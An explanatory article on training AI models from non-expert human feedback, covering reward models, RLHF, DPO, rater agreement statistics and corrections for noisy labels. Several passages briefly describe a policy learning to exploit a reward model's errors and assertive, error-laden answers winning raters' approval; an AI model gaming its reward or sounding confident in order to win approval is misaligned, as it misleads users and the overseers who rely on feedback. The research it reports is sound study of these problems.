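# Learning from non-expert human feedback when preferences change: why standard supervised learning fits poorly

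## What does supervised learning assume about its labels?

Supervised learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program learns from labelled examples. For instance, someone labels a few thousand emails "spam" or "not spam". An algorithm then adjusts the parameters of a model, which is a mathematical function from emails to labels, until the model reproduces most of the labels, in the hope that it will also label new emails correctly. Developers of chatbots, image generators and some robots use the same procedure on human feedback, where the label records a judgement, such as which of two answers a person preferred or whether they gave a reply a thumbs up. The people judging are often not experts. They make mistakes, judge things against whatever they have just seen, and change their minds. How well supervised learning works with such labels depends on assumptions that are easy to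 overlook when sorting email.

### Minimising average loss

von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, set the problem up as follows. There is a space of inputs (emails) and a space of labels, and an unknown probability distribution $P$ generates pairs of the two. The training data are $n$ such pairs, $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$, each an independent draw from $P$. A loss function $\ell$ puts a price on mistakes. The simplest one charges 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one; for numerical labels a common choice is the squared difference between label and prediction. The quantity to make small is the risk, the loss that a model $f$ would incur on average over everything $P$ can produce. Nobody can compute the risk, because nobody knows $P$, so the algorithm minimises the average loss over the training examples instead:

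$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(y_i,f(x_i)\big)$$

A filter that gets 3 of 100 training emails wrong has an average loss of 0.03. If there are many examples and the model is not so flexible that it memorises them, its loss on new emails will be close to that.

The choice of loss also determines what the model predicts when people label the same input differently. *Machine Learning* (2025) notes that engineers often design the loss so that the best-fitting function has some property they want. The best prediction for an input is the average of its labels under squared loss, and the most common label under 0-or-1 loss.

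### Four assumptions

Anyone who trains a system on human judgements in this way takes four things for granted:

1. Errors in the labels average out around the right answer.
2. The target stays fixed, so that the right label for an input today is still the right label later.
3. The learner does not affect which examples arise or how people label them.
4. Predicting the labels well is what the designer wants.

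Requiring label errors to average out is weaker than requiring every label to be correct. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf introduce label noise with the example of people who sort email by hand and sometimes mark a message wrongly. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that email $x$ gets the label "spam". The best possible classifier answers "spam" whenever $\eta(x)$ is at least one half. If raters mislabel one email in ten, $\eta(x)$ is 0.9 for real spam, and a classifier with enough data gets these emails right even though a tenth of its training labels were wrong. These mistakes are random errors, which scatter around the right answer and cancel out. But suppose six people in ten mark a newsletter as spam because they forgot they signed up for it. More labels then make the classifier more likely to give the wrong answer. This is systematic error, which many raters share, so it does not cancel out.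 The same distinction applies to numerical ratings. If each rating is the right score plus an error whose average is zero, a model trained with squared loss recovers the right score with enough ratings. If the errors average half a point, the model ends up half a point off, however many ratings it gets.

The mathematics still holds in the newsletter case. The standard theory puts no restriction on $P$, and it guarantees only good prediction of the labels that people will give. The designer adds the assumption that those labels indicate the right answer.

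The theory does, by contrast, assume a fixed target, since its distribution $P$ has no time parameter. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), a textbook on neural networks, gives the example of car photographs. Images from a short period satisfy the assumption, but images from several decades do not, because cars have changed. The inputs change in that example, but with human judgements the label on an unchanged input can change too, as when someone enjoys a chatbot's jokes in March and finds them irritating by June.

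The model $f$ also does not appear in $P$, so supervised learning assumes that the model does not influence the data it learns from. Drug discovery is a standard example of unrepresentative data chosen by people. Lab tests are expensive, so chemists pick by hand which compounds to test, and the labelled compounds do not represent the rest. A spam filter partly determines its own data, because spammers rewrite whatever it catches. A chatbot determines nearly all of its data, because it writes the answers that people judge.

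The assumption that we want good predictions suits a spam filter, which has hardly any other purpose. It fits a language model (a system that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment) less well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should learn that the misconception exists, but nobody wants the model to assert it in half of its answers on the subject, as it would if it predicted human text faithfully.

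### Turning judgements into rewards

Some questions have a right answer that can serve as the label. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts asking who the president of the United States is with asking which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. The poem question has no right answer, so developers collect preference comparisons, in which a person sees two outputs and says which one they prefer. The resulting label is relative, and both outputs may be wrong. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, on a five- or eight-point scale, but the usual training method uses only which output was preferred.

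To learn from comparisons, researchers suppose that the person has a reward function in mind, $r(x,y)$, which scores a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Nobody observes the scores. The Bradley-Terry model links them to the choices people make:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have the same reward, people choose each one half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, people choose A 73% of the time; a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. These percentages depend only on the gap, so adding 100 to every reward changes none of them, and a reward of 4.2 is meaningful only when compared with another reward.

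This is a stronger version of the assumption that errors average out. It requires people to choose the worse answer at the rate that the formula gives for that gap, not just to choose the better answer most of the time, because the fit estimates the gap from the rate of disagreement. A 73-27 split, for example, implies a gap of $\ln(0.73/0.27)$, which is about 1. Careless raters shrink the estimated gap, and raters who never disagree push it towards infinity, even if one answer is only slightly better. The formula also doesn't distinguish between different sources of a 73-27 split. One person might choose A on 73 occasions out of 100, or 73 people in 100 might firmly prefer A while the other 27 firmly prefer B. The fitted reward is the same in both cases, although in the second the 27 have made no error.

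### The reward model, RLHF and DPO

A reward model is a model that developers fit to such comparisons in order to estimate the reward function. They usually take a language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. The loss for one comparison, with $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the other, is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. Take a pair that people split 73-27. A reward model that puts the gap at 0 has an average loss of 0.69 on it. At a gap of 1 the loss falls to 0.58, and at a gap of 2 it climbs back to 0.67. The minimum lies where the predicted split matches the real one. As Rafailov and colleagues observe, this is ordinary binary classification, so the reward model is supervised learning in the full sense and all four assumptions apply to it.

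It is also one step in a longer procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known through ChatGPT. For language models RLHF usually has three phases. Developers first fine-tune the model on good example responses, which is supervised learning again. They then have it produce pairs of responses, collect people's preferences between them and fit the reward model. In the last phase the language model becomes a policy, meaning a rule by which a learner chooses what to do or say. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise

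$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this phase. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for that movement.

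The penalty is there partly because the assumption about the learner's influence fails in this last phase. The reward model learned from responses that the old model wrote, and its scores are reliable for responses like those, but the policy writes different ones as it changes. This phase also strains the assumption about prediction. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers fit the reward function to comparisons but then use it to train an agent, and that this mismatch can lead to worse policies. A reward model may rank 95 pairs in 100 correctly, yet the policy, which is trained to maximize the reward model's score, may learn to produce the kind of response found in the other 5.

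Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution, in which the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving that for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, is far too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

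$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Training raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones, with the strongest updates on pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order. With $\beta$ at 0.1, expressing a 73% preference requires shifting the odds between the two responses by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, relative to the old model. Small changes in each token's probability can produce this shift, because the probability of a long response is the product of hundreds of token probabilities.

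*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes DPO as an alignment method similar to supervised learning. This similarity makes DPO simpler than RLHF, and it takes less compute. DPO also depends more heavily on supervised learning's assumptions about labels, because in its basic form it learns from one fixed set of comparisons and its loss does not account for when they were made.

### Why ask people who are not experts?

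A lay rater is someone who judges outputs or behaviour without special expertise in the task, such as a user, a crowd worker or the owner of a robot. An expert can check an answer against their knowledge of the subject and could often have produced a good one themselves. Whether someone is a lay rater depends on the task. A pharmacist is an expert on drug interactions but a lay rater of Python code, and a professional annotator may have a lot of practice comparing answers but know little about their subject matter.

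Lay feedback is attractive partly because judging a task is easier than doing it. Lambert notes that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. Similarly, people can evaluate a robot without being able to perform its task well. Learning from demonstrations, the main alternative, needs good demonstrators, and Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Lay feedback can also cost less. Lambert gives about $500,000 as the size of a smaller contract for preference data from a commercial vendor, whereas a thumbs-up button, or a choice among four generated images, collects labels from people who are already using the product.

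The remaining reason to use non-expert feedback, apart from saving money, is that users are the authority on their own preferences. No expert could correct a user's label on whether an explanation was too long or its tone too chirpy, although a pharmacist should overrule the user on whether a dosage is correct. Much feedback mixes the two kinds of judgment. When a user clicks on the better answer, the choice reflects both what they want and what they believe to be true, and only the belief can be wrong in the way that a spam label can.

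### Three ways for the target to move

"Unstable preferences" can mean that a person's reports change, that their preferences change, or that the fitted reward model changes during training.

A rater's reported preferences can change even when their underlying preferences don't. For example, a tired rater clicks at random, and a rater who has just read five terrible answers scores a mediocre one generously. Lambert mentions a related worry that labelling many examples in a row may change a person's preferences, while model fitting treats each label as independent of the last.

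Preferences also change over time. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) lists new information and social influence among the causes, along with changes in who is asked, which can shift a dataset without any individual changing their mind. Standard methods cannot represent this drift, so it shows up as noise. Suppose 80% of people preferred answer A two years ago and 30% do now, with equally many labels from each date. In the pooled data, 55% prefer A, so the model learns a slight preference for A, which matches neither period. The paper's own variant of DPO gives recent comparisons more weight.

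In RLHF the reward model can change as well. Many versions of the procedure alternate between collecting comparisons, refitting the reward model and training the policy. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the policy then learns in a non-stationary environment, one that changes over time. The same response can score well one week and badly the next, even if no rater has changed their mind.

When someone who used to choose A now chooses B, the labels don't show whether their preference changed or only their report of it. A designer would want to correct a distorted report but follow a real change of preference. Shifting reports break the assumption that errors average out, unless the shifts are purely random, in which case collecting more labels corrects for them. If the reports depend on the learner's recent behavior (policy-dependent feedback), they also break the assumption that the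 learner doesn't affect its labels. Changing preferences break the assumption of a fixed target, and also the assumption about the learner's influence if the system helped change them. Refitting a reward model during training changes the target too, but only for the policy. Developers usually refit it because the policy has begun to produce examples that the old comparisons didn't cover.

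## How often are lay raters wrong, and do more labels fix it?

When a task has a right answer, researchers can count a lay rater's mistakes. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, on whether "they" was singular or plural. The workers were right about 69% of the time, and those who had described themselves as experts in English did no better than the rest. Local students with expertise in English, who spoke it as a second language, were right 80.8% of the time.

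Most feedback on chatbots has no answer key, so researchers measure how often raters agree with each other, with experts, or with their own earlier answers. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than a check against known answers, because people can agree on a wrong answer.

### How often raters agree

Two people who flip coins over a pair of answers will choose the same one half the time. To allow for this, researchers often report a statistic called kappa:

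$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate that chance would produce. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.43. Kappa was higher for reports on law (0.50) than on the arts (0.35).

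Agreement is lower in some widely used preference data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labels behind two public datasets that had been released with only combined labels. Kappa was 0.27 in MultiPref, where crowd workers and experts both label every pair, and 0.39 in HelpSteer2. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report 0.89 for a newer dataset of 40,000 comparisons. They recruited annotators more selectively, using software engineers for the coding questions, for example. They also collected three to five labels per comparison, kept the three that agreed best, and dropped the comparison if even those were far apart. They calculated kappa after this filtering, so it doesn't measure how often the annotators disagreed.

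How often judges appear to disagree also depends on how ties are counted. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human judges of research ideas gave the same verdict on 44% of comparisons and opposite verdicts on 10%. In the remaining 46%, one judge had a preference and the other called it a tie.

Lay raters also disagree with experts. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined the 2,885 MultiPref comparisons on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The two groups still gave different labels on 23.6% of them and named opposite winners on 9.2%. These comparisons are probably easier than the rest, so the groups likely disagree more on the others. But the experts are a weak standard for judging the crowd workers, since the two experts on a comparison disagreed 50.1% of the time across the whole dataset. In a smaller test, *Reward-Robust RLHF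 in LLMs* (2024) compared trained in-house annotators with members of the public on 209 pairs of answers. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% and opposite verdicts on 4.5%.

People also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge pairs of answers to questions they had once put to ChatGPT, then judge the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases (51 of 75). The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other answer. Still, the raters were judging answers to their own questions, so an expert would have had little to correct.

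### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose that every pair has one right answer and that each rater independently picks it with probability $p$. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

$$a=p^2+(1-p)^2$$

For the experts who agreed 71.4% of the time, this gives a $p$ of about 83%. If the ten people in the memory study had a settled favourite in each pair, their 68% self-agreement means they picked it 80% of the time. Individual labels can therefore be correct a good deal more often than two labels agree.

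*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound on the performance of any model trained on its labels. Under the assumptions above, that bound is too low, because a model that always chose the right report would match a single expert 83% of the time and the majority of three experts 92% of the time. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) found a similar gap in labels for hate speech on TikTok. An expert who relabelled 120 items agreed with individual crowd workers more (kappa 0.65) than the workers agreed with each other (0.47). The expert matched the workers' majority on 88.3% of all items and on 96.3% of those where the workers were unanimous.

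However, the equation has two solutions, because raters who are right 17% of the time agree with each other as often as raters who are right 83% of the time. Telling which kind of raters they are requires checking at least a sample of their labels against the right answers.

### What a majority vote can fix

Developers commonly assume, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes, that rater errors average out over enough labels. The arithmetic is encouraging if raters err independently and are right more often than not. With three raters, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

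$$p^3+3p^2(1-p)$$

If each rater is right 70% of the time, this comes to $0.343+0.441$, or 78%. The table gives the same calculation for larger groups and for a question that each rater gets right only 45% of the time.

| Number of raters | Majority right if each is right 70% of the time | Majority right if each is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 45% |
| 3 | 78% | 43% |
| 5 | 84% | 41% |
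| 11 | 92% | 37% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 16% |

The last column shows a shared misconception, such as when 55% of raters believe that the capital of Australia is Sydney rather than Canberra.

A real dataset contains both kinds of question, so the average accuracy of its raters is a poor predictor of how much extra labels would help. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on six questions in ten and 40% of the time on the other four. Their average accuracy is 70%, as in the middle column. But a majority vote of 11 raters gets nearly all of the first group right and only a quarter of the second, so its overall accuracy is also 70%, no better than a single rater's. With a very large number of raters, accuracy falls to 60%.

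Scoring whole systems also averages labels across questions. Jha ranked the six chatbots in MultiPref separately by expert and crowd-worker labels and got identical rankings, because most of the differences on individual questions cancelled out. Jha warns against relying much on this agreement, since changing the group of raters still moved each chatbot's win rate by about two percentage points. With ten chatbots spread over the same range, Jha estimates an 86% chance that at least one would change places. A reward model learns from individual comparisons, so a stable ranking of six systems does not show that its training labels are sound.

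### Where a few cheap labels matched an expert

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) made the classic case for lay labels in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*. They collected ten labels per item for five language tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can do small jobs for a few cents. Experts had already labelled the same items.

In one task, lay workers and experts rated 100 news headlines from 0 to 100 for six emotions, and also for how positive or negative they were. Across the six emotions, a single worker's scores had an average correlation of 0.42 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.58 for a single expert. But the average of four workers did as well as one expert. The number of workers needed ranged from two for anger, disgust and sadness to nine for surprise, and for fear even ten fell slightly short.

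On the other tasks, ten workers together did about as well as earlier experts or studies wherever there was a figure to compare with:

- Their average scores for the similarity of 30 pairs of words correlated at 0.952 with published scores; an earlier study had reached 0.958.
- On whether one sentence follows from another, their majority was right 89.7% of the time. Experts had agreed with each other on 91% to 96% of such items.
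- On which of two events in a text happened first, the majority was right 94% of the time.
- On which kind of president a passage meant, such as the head of a company or of a country, the majority was right in all but one of 177 cases. In that case nine of the ten workers had outvoted the official label, and the official label turned out to be wrong.

All 21,690 labels cost $25.82. Snow and colleagues also trained a simple program to predict the emotion scores of new headlines. For five of the seven scores, the program did better when trained on one worker label per headline than on one expert's labels, though neither version predicted well. They suggest that one expert's personal biases affect the whole dataset, while those of many workers partly offset each other.

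The choice of tasks helps explain these results. Snow and colleagues picked tasks they expected to come naturally to non-experts and limited the answers to multiple choice or a number in a fixed range. Nearly everything a worker needed to answer was also on the screen. Anyone who reads English can tell whether a headline is sad. The mistakes are mostly slips and differences in how people use the scale, and averaging removes them. Judging whether a chatbot's account of a drug interaction is correct requires knowledge that is not on the screen, and people without it will tend to rely on the same clues.

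### Mistakes that raters share

One such clue is how confident an answer sounds. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested this by having chatbots write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to be cautious and uncertain in some cases and assertive and persuasive in others. Crowd workers marked each answer for factual errors and were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. Because tone might change how many errors an answer really contained, the researchers checked 300 answers themselves. The table shows how many answers each group marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

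| Hidden instruction | Marked by crowd workers | Marked by the authors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authors counted about twice as many errors in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones, while the workers counted about a third as many. The authors' percentages are rough because they spread their 300 checks over five settings, and may be biased because they knew what they were testing for. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too large for these problems to explain.

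Inattention does not seem to explain it either. In the first part of the study, workers marked down answers that belonged to a different question over 97% of the time. They also agreed fairly well on factual errors (0.64 on a statistic similar to kappa), but raters also agree when most of them miss an error. In that case, majority voting makes things worse. If each rater has a 30% chance of spotting an error, a majority of 11 will report it only 8% of the time. Flagging an answer when any one of the 11 objects would catch 98% of such errors, but it would also raise more false alarms.

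A separate group of workers scored the overall quality of answers from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors had much less effect. Longer answers got higher scores until they began to repeat themselves. Assertiveness and quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, but this alone doesn't show that tone raised the scores, because better answers may also sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues cite a similar result from Kabir and colleagues (2023), who compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with human ones. Although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors, people preferred them 39% of the time, which Kabir and colleagues attribute to the answers' length and chatty style.

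More recent studies have found shared errors in other kinds of judgement. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy. How much harm this does depends on the type of label. If the workers were equally generous to every reply, the error would disappear in preference comparisons, where only the difference between two replies counts. A liking for confident answers does not disappear, because it favours one answer in the pair. It is also easy for a reward model to learn, since confident wording looks much the same on every subject. (What happens when a chatbot is then trained to win such raters over is the subject of a later section.)

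Even careless labelling can push ratings in one direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked at 100 people who had rated the harmfulness of various prompts from 0 to 100. One gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. The more inconsistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale itself may explain some of this. Someone who rates everything 100 will look consistent, and a careless rating of a prompt that deserves 95 can err much further downward than upward. By contrast, when raters choose between two answers, random clicking shrinks the gap in votes but does not on average reverse it.

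### When there is no right label

All of this assumes that one answer is better, which is often untrue of preferences. Zhang and colleagues found that raters had diverging preferences on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, excluding pairs where everyone was close to indifferent. They then sorted a sample of these pairs by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. The most common cause was length, which played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. For example, two answers to a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Unclear prompts accounted for 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers for 14% and 24%. These percentages depend on judgement, and the three researchers who sorted the pairs agreed only moderately, with a kappa just under 0.6.

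If three people prefer the short answer about necklaces and two prefer the long one, a majority vote records the same label as if all five had preferred the short one. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models scored two answers about as far apart when people disagreed over which was better as when they agreed, even when the models were trained on every individual label. As *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) notes, annotation researchers have argued since at least 2015 that such disagreement can carry meaning and that majority voting can erase it.

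Voting can also produce results that no set of scores could fit. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Bradley-Terry model can only give all three answers the same reward. This problem has also come up in practice. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recalls that human comparisons of machine translations, a standard way to evaluate them around 2011, often failed to yield a consistent order.

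Asking the same person twice helps to separate error from disagreement. If people repeat their own choices but differ from one another, they probably have different preferences, and a developer should keep that information. If they do not repeat their own choices, there may be little information to keep. Ghafouri and colleagues describe someone who rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They also point out that consistent raters may interpret "helpful" differently, one as informative and another as emotionally supportive. In that case the remedy is a clearer question. Catching a shared misconception requires looking up the answer, because people who believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia will say so both times.

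## How can a model learn from raters of unknown reliability?

A majority vote gives a careless rater the same weight as a careful one. Developers could weight the votes if they knew how reliable each rater was, and could work out that reliability if they knew the right answers, but they usually know neither. If several raters have labelled the same items, developers can estimate both at once. If each item has only one label, they can correct the training loss for an assumed rate of mistakes. Numerical ratings need different treatment, because a 7 from one person may mean the same as a 4 from another, or as a 5 from the same person twenty minutes earlier.

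### Estimating reliability and answers together

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a model for cases such as several doctors assessing the same patient. The model treats the right answer for each item as unknown and describes each rater by a table of error rates, showing how often the rater gives each label for each possible right answer. A rater who misses most errors but never raises a false alarm therefore gets a different table from one who flags everything.

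The expectation-maximisation algorithm fits the model by alternating between two steps. It estimates the correct answers from the labels, giving more weight to reliable raters, then re-estimates each rater's reliability from how well their labels match those answers. It stops when the estimates no longer change.

For example, suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo check five chatbot answers for factual errors, and Ben skips the last one. For simplicity, assume that each rater's accuracy is the same for answers with and without errors, and that an answer is as likely to contain an error as not. The last three columns show the estimated probability that each answer contains an error.

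| Answer | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Start (share of votes) | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | error | error | error | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| 2 | fine | fine | error | 33% | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | error | error | fine | 67% | 90% | 99% |
| 4 | fine | fine | fine | 0% | 3% | 1% |
| 5 | error | (none) | fine | 50% | 66% | 88% |

At the start, Ana's labels are right with probability 1 on answers 1 and 4, two thirds on answers 2 and 3, and one half on answer 5. Her estimated accuracy is the average over the five answers, 77%. The same calculation gives 83% for Ben and 63% for Cleo.

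Under this model, a label from a rater with accuracy $p$ multiplies the odds in its favour by $p/(1-p)$, which is 3.3 for Ana, 5 for Ben and 1.7 for Cleo. On answer 3, Ana and Ben outweigh Cleo by about 9.5 to 1, so the probability of an error is 90%. On answer 5, where the vote was tied, Ana now outweighs Cleo by 1.9 to 1, so her label has a 66% probability of being correct. The new probabilities change the accuracies to 88% for Ana, 94% for Ben and 49% for Cleo, which produce the last column. The loop eventually settles on 100% for Ana and Ben and 40% for Cleo.

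Two people agreeing four times is far too little evidence for an estimated accuracy of 100%. Practical versions often start by crediting each rater with a few imaginary right and wrong labels, which keeps the estimates away from 0% and 100%.

The information about accuracy comes from how often pairs of raters agree, as it did for raters who were all equally accurate. If raters 1 and 2 have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and err independently, their rate of agreement $a_{12}$ satisfies

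$$2a_{12}-1=(2p_1-1)(2p_2-1)$$

With two raters there is one equation and two unknowns. Agreement of 82% fits two raters who are each right 90% of the time, but it also fits one perfect rater and one who is right 82% of the time. A third rater adds two more equations, and then there are as many equations as unknowns. If raters 1 and 2 agree 82% of the time and each agrees with rater 3 58% of the time, their accuracies are 90%, 90% and 60%. (There is again a mirror-image solution, here 10%, 10% and 40%, which developers rule out by assuming that most raters are better than chance.)

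Each of the three pairs of raters needs to label many of the same items. With only 20 shared items, a true agreement rate of 82% will often be measured as low as 73% or as high as 91%, and the accuracies estimated from it will be wrong too. The method also assumes that a rater is equally reliable on every subject, which would not hold for a pharmacist who labels both drug questions and Python code.

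### Correcting for a known rate of mistakes

Many preference datasets have only one label per comparison, so there is no overlap to learn from. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, start from an assumed flip rate $\varepsilon$, the probability that a label is the opposite of the right one. They then change the loss so that, on average, the flips have no effect. If $\ell(f(x),y)$ is the ordinary loss for label $y$ and $-y$ is the opposite label, the corrected loss is

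$$\tilde\ell(f(x),y)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(f(x),y)-\varepsilon\,\ell(f(x),-y)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Take a flip rate of 20%. Let $a$ be the ordinary loss on the right label and $b$ the loss on the wrong one. Raters give the right label 80% of the time, and the corrected loss is then $(0.8a-0.2b)/0.6$. The other 20% of the time it is $(0.8b-0.2a)/0.6$. The average is

$$0.8\cdot\frac{0.8a-0.2b}{0.6}+0.2\cdot\frac{0.8b-0.2a}{0.6}=\frac{0.64a-0.04a}{0.6}=a$$

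On average, the corrected loss equals the loss the model would have had on clean labels. Suppose a filter gives a spam email a 90% chance of being spam. Its log loss is 0.11 if the label is right and 2.30 if it is wrong, so if 20% of labels are wrong, the ordinary loss averages 0.54. The corrected loss is −0.63 for the right label and 3.03 for the wrong one, which averages 0.11, the same as with clean labels.

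The correction makes each label count for more in both directions and relies on the right labels outnumbering the wrong ones, since it does not identify which are wrong. The useful signal in a label is proportional to $1-2\varepsilon$, while the scatter stays about the same. Because the scatter in an average falls only with the square root of the number of labels, the number needed grows by a factor of roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$.

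| Flip rate | Labels needed for each clean label |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 6.3 |
| 40% | 25 |
| 45% | 100 |
| 49% | 2,500 |

At 50% the formula divides by zero, as it should, because such labels are coin flips.

Natarajan and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments. On an artificial dataset with two cleanly separated classes, the corrected loss gave 98.5% accuracy even with 40% of the training labels flipped. It did worse on real datasets with a few hundred examples each. Accuracy at diagnosing diabetes was 76.0% with 20% of labels flipped and 65.9% with 40% flipped, while answering "no" for everyone would have scored about 65%. For heart disease, accuracy fell from 83.0% to 57.0%, while always giving the more common answer would have scored about 56%.

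Their general formula allows a different flip rate for each label, which suits lay raters better. Suppose raters miss 40% of factual errors and never raise a false alarm. An ordinary classifier trained on their labels will flag an answer only if the chance of an error is above 83%, because below that fewer than half of the labels are "error". The corrected loss moves this threshold back to 50%. This works even if raters miss 90% of errors, because the two flip rates only have to add up to less than 100%. But someone has to know the rates, and the misses have to be random among the answers that contain errors.

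### Robust DPO

Flipped labels do more damage to preference comparisons than to a spam filter, because the Bradley-Terry model estimates how large a reward gap is from how often raters disagree. If 20% of labels are flipped, a pair that people would split 73-27 shows up as 64-36, and the estimated gap falls from 1 to 0.57. A 95-5 split shows up as 77-23, and the estimated gap falls from 3 to 1.2. No pair can look more one-sided than 80-20, so the estimated gap can't exceed 1.4, however bad the worse answer is.

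*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) applies the corrected loss to direct preference optimization (DPO). In ordinary DPO, each comparison pushes the policy towards the labelled winner with a strength of 1 minus the probability the policy gives to that label. Robust DPO adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to this strength, which is one third at a flip rate $\varepsilon$ of 20%. Flipped labels also push harder, but they are the minority. An older fix, conservative DPO, subtracts $\varepsilon$ instead, so at a 20% flip rate it stops pushing once the policy predicts the label with 80% confidence. This curbs overconfidence but leaves the gaps compressed.

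They tested the method on a language model that had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier scored the results from 0 to 1 and also supplied the preference labels, so the researchers knew the right label for every pair. They flipped the labels on 40% of the 10,000 training pairs. Ordinary DPO then scored 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83, while robust DPO scored 0.99, the same as DPO with clean labels. A similar correction to the reward model in RLHF raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94. According to the table above, flipping 40% of the labels should require 25 times as much data, so robust DPO probably recovered fully because sounding positive is easy to learn.

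The gain was smaller on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, where nobody knows the true flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values for it and got the best results with 10%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO. Another language model judged which responses won.

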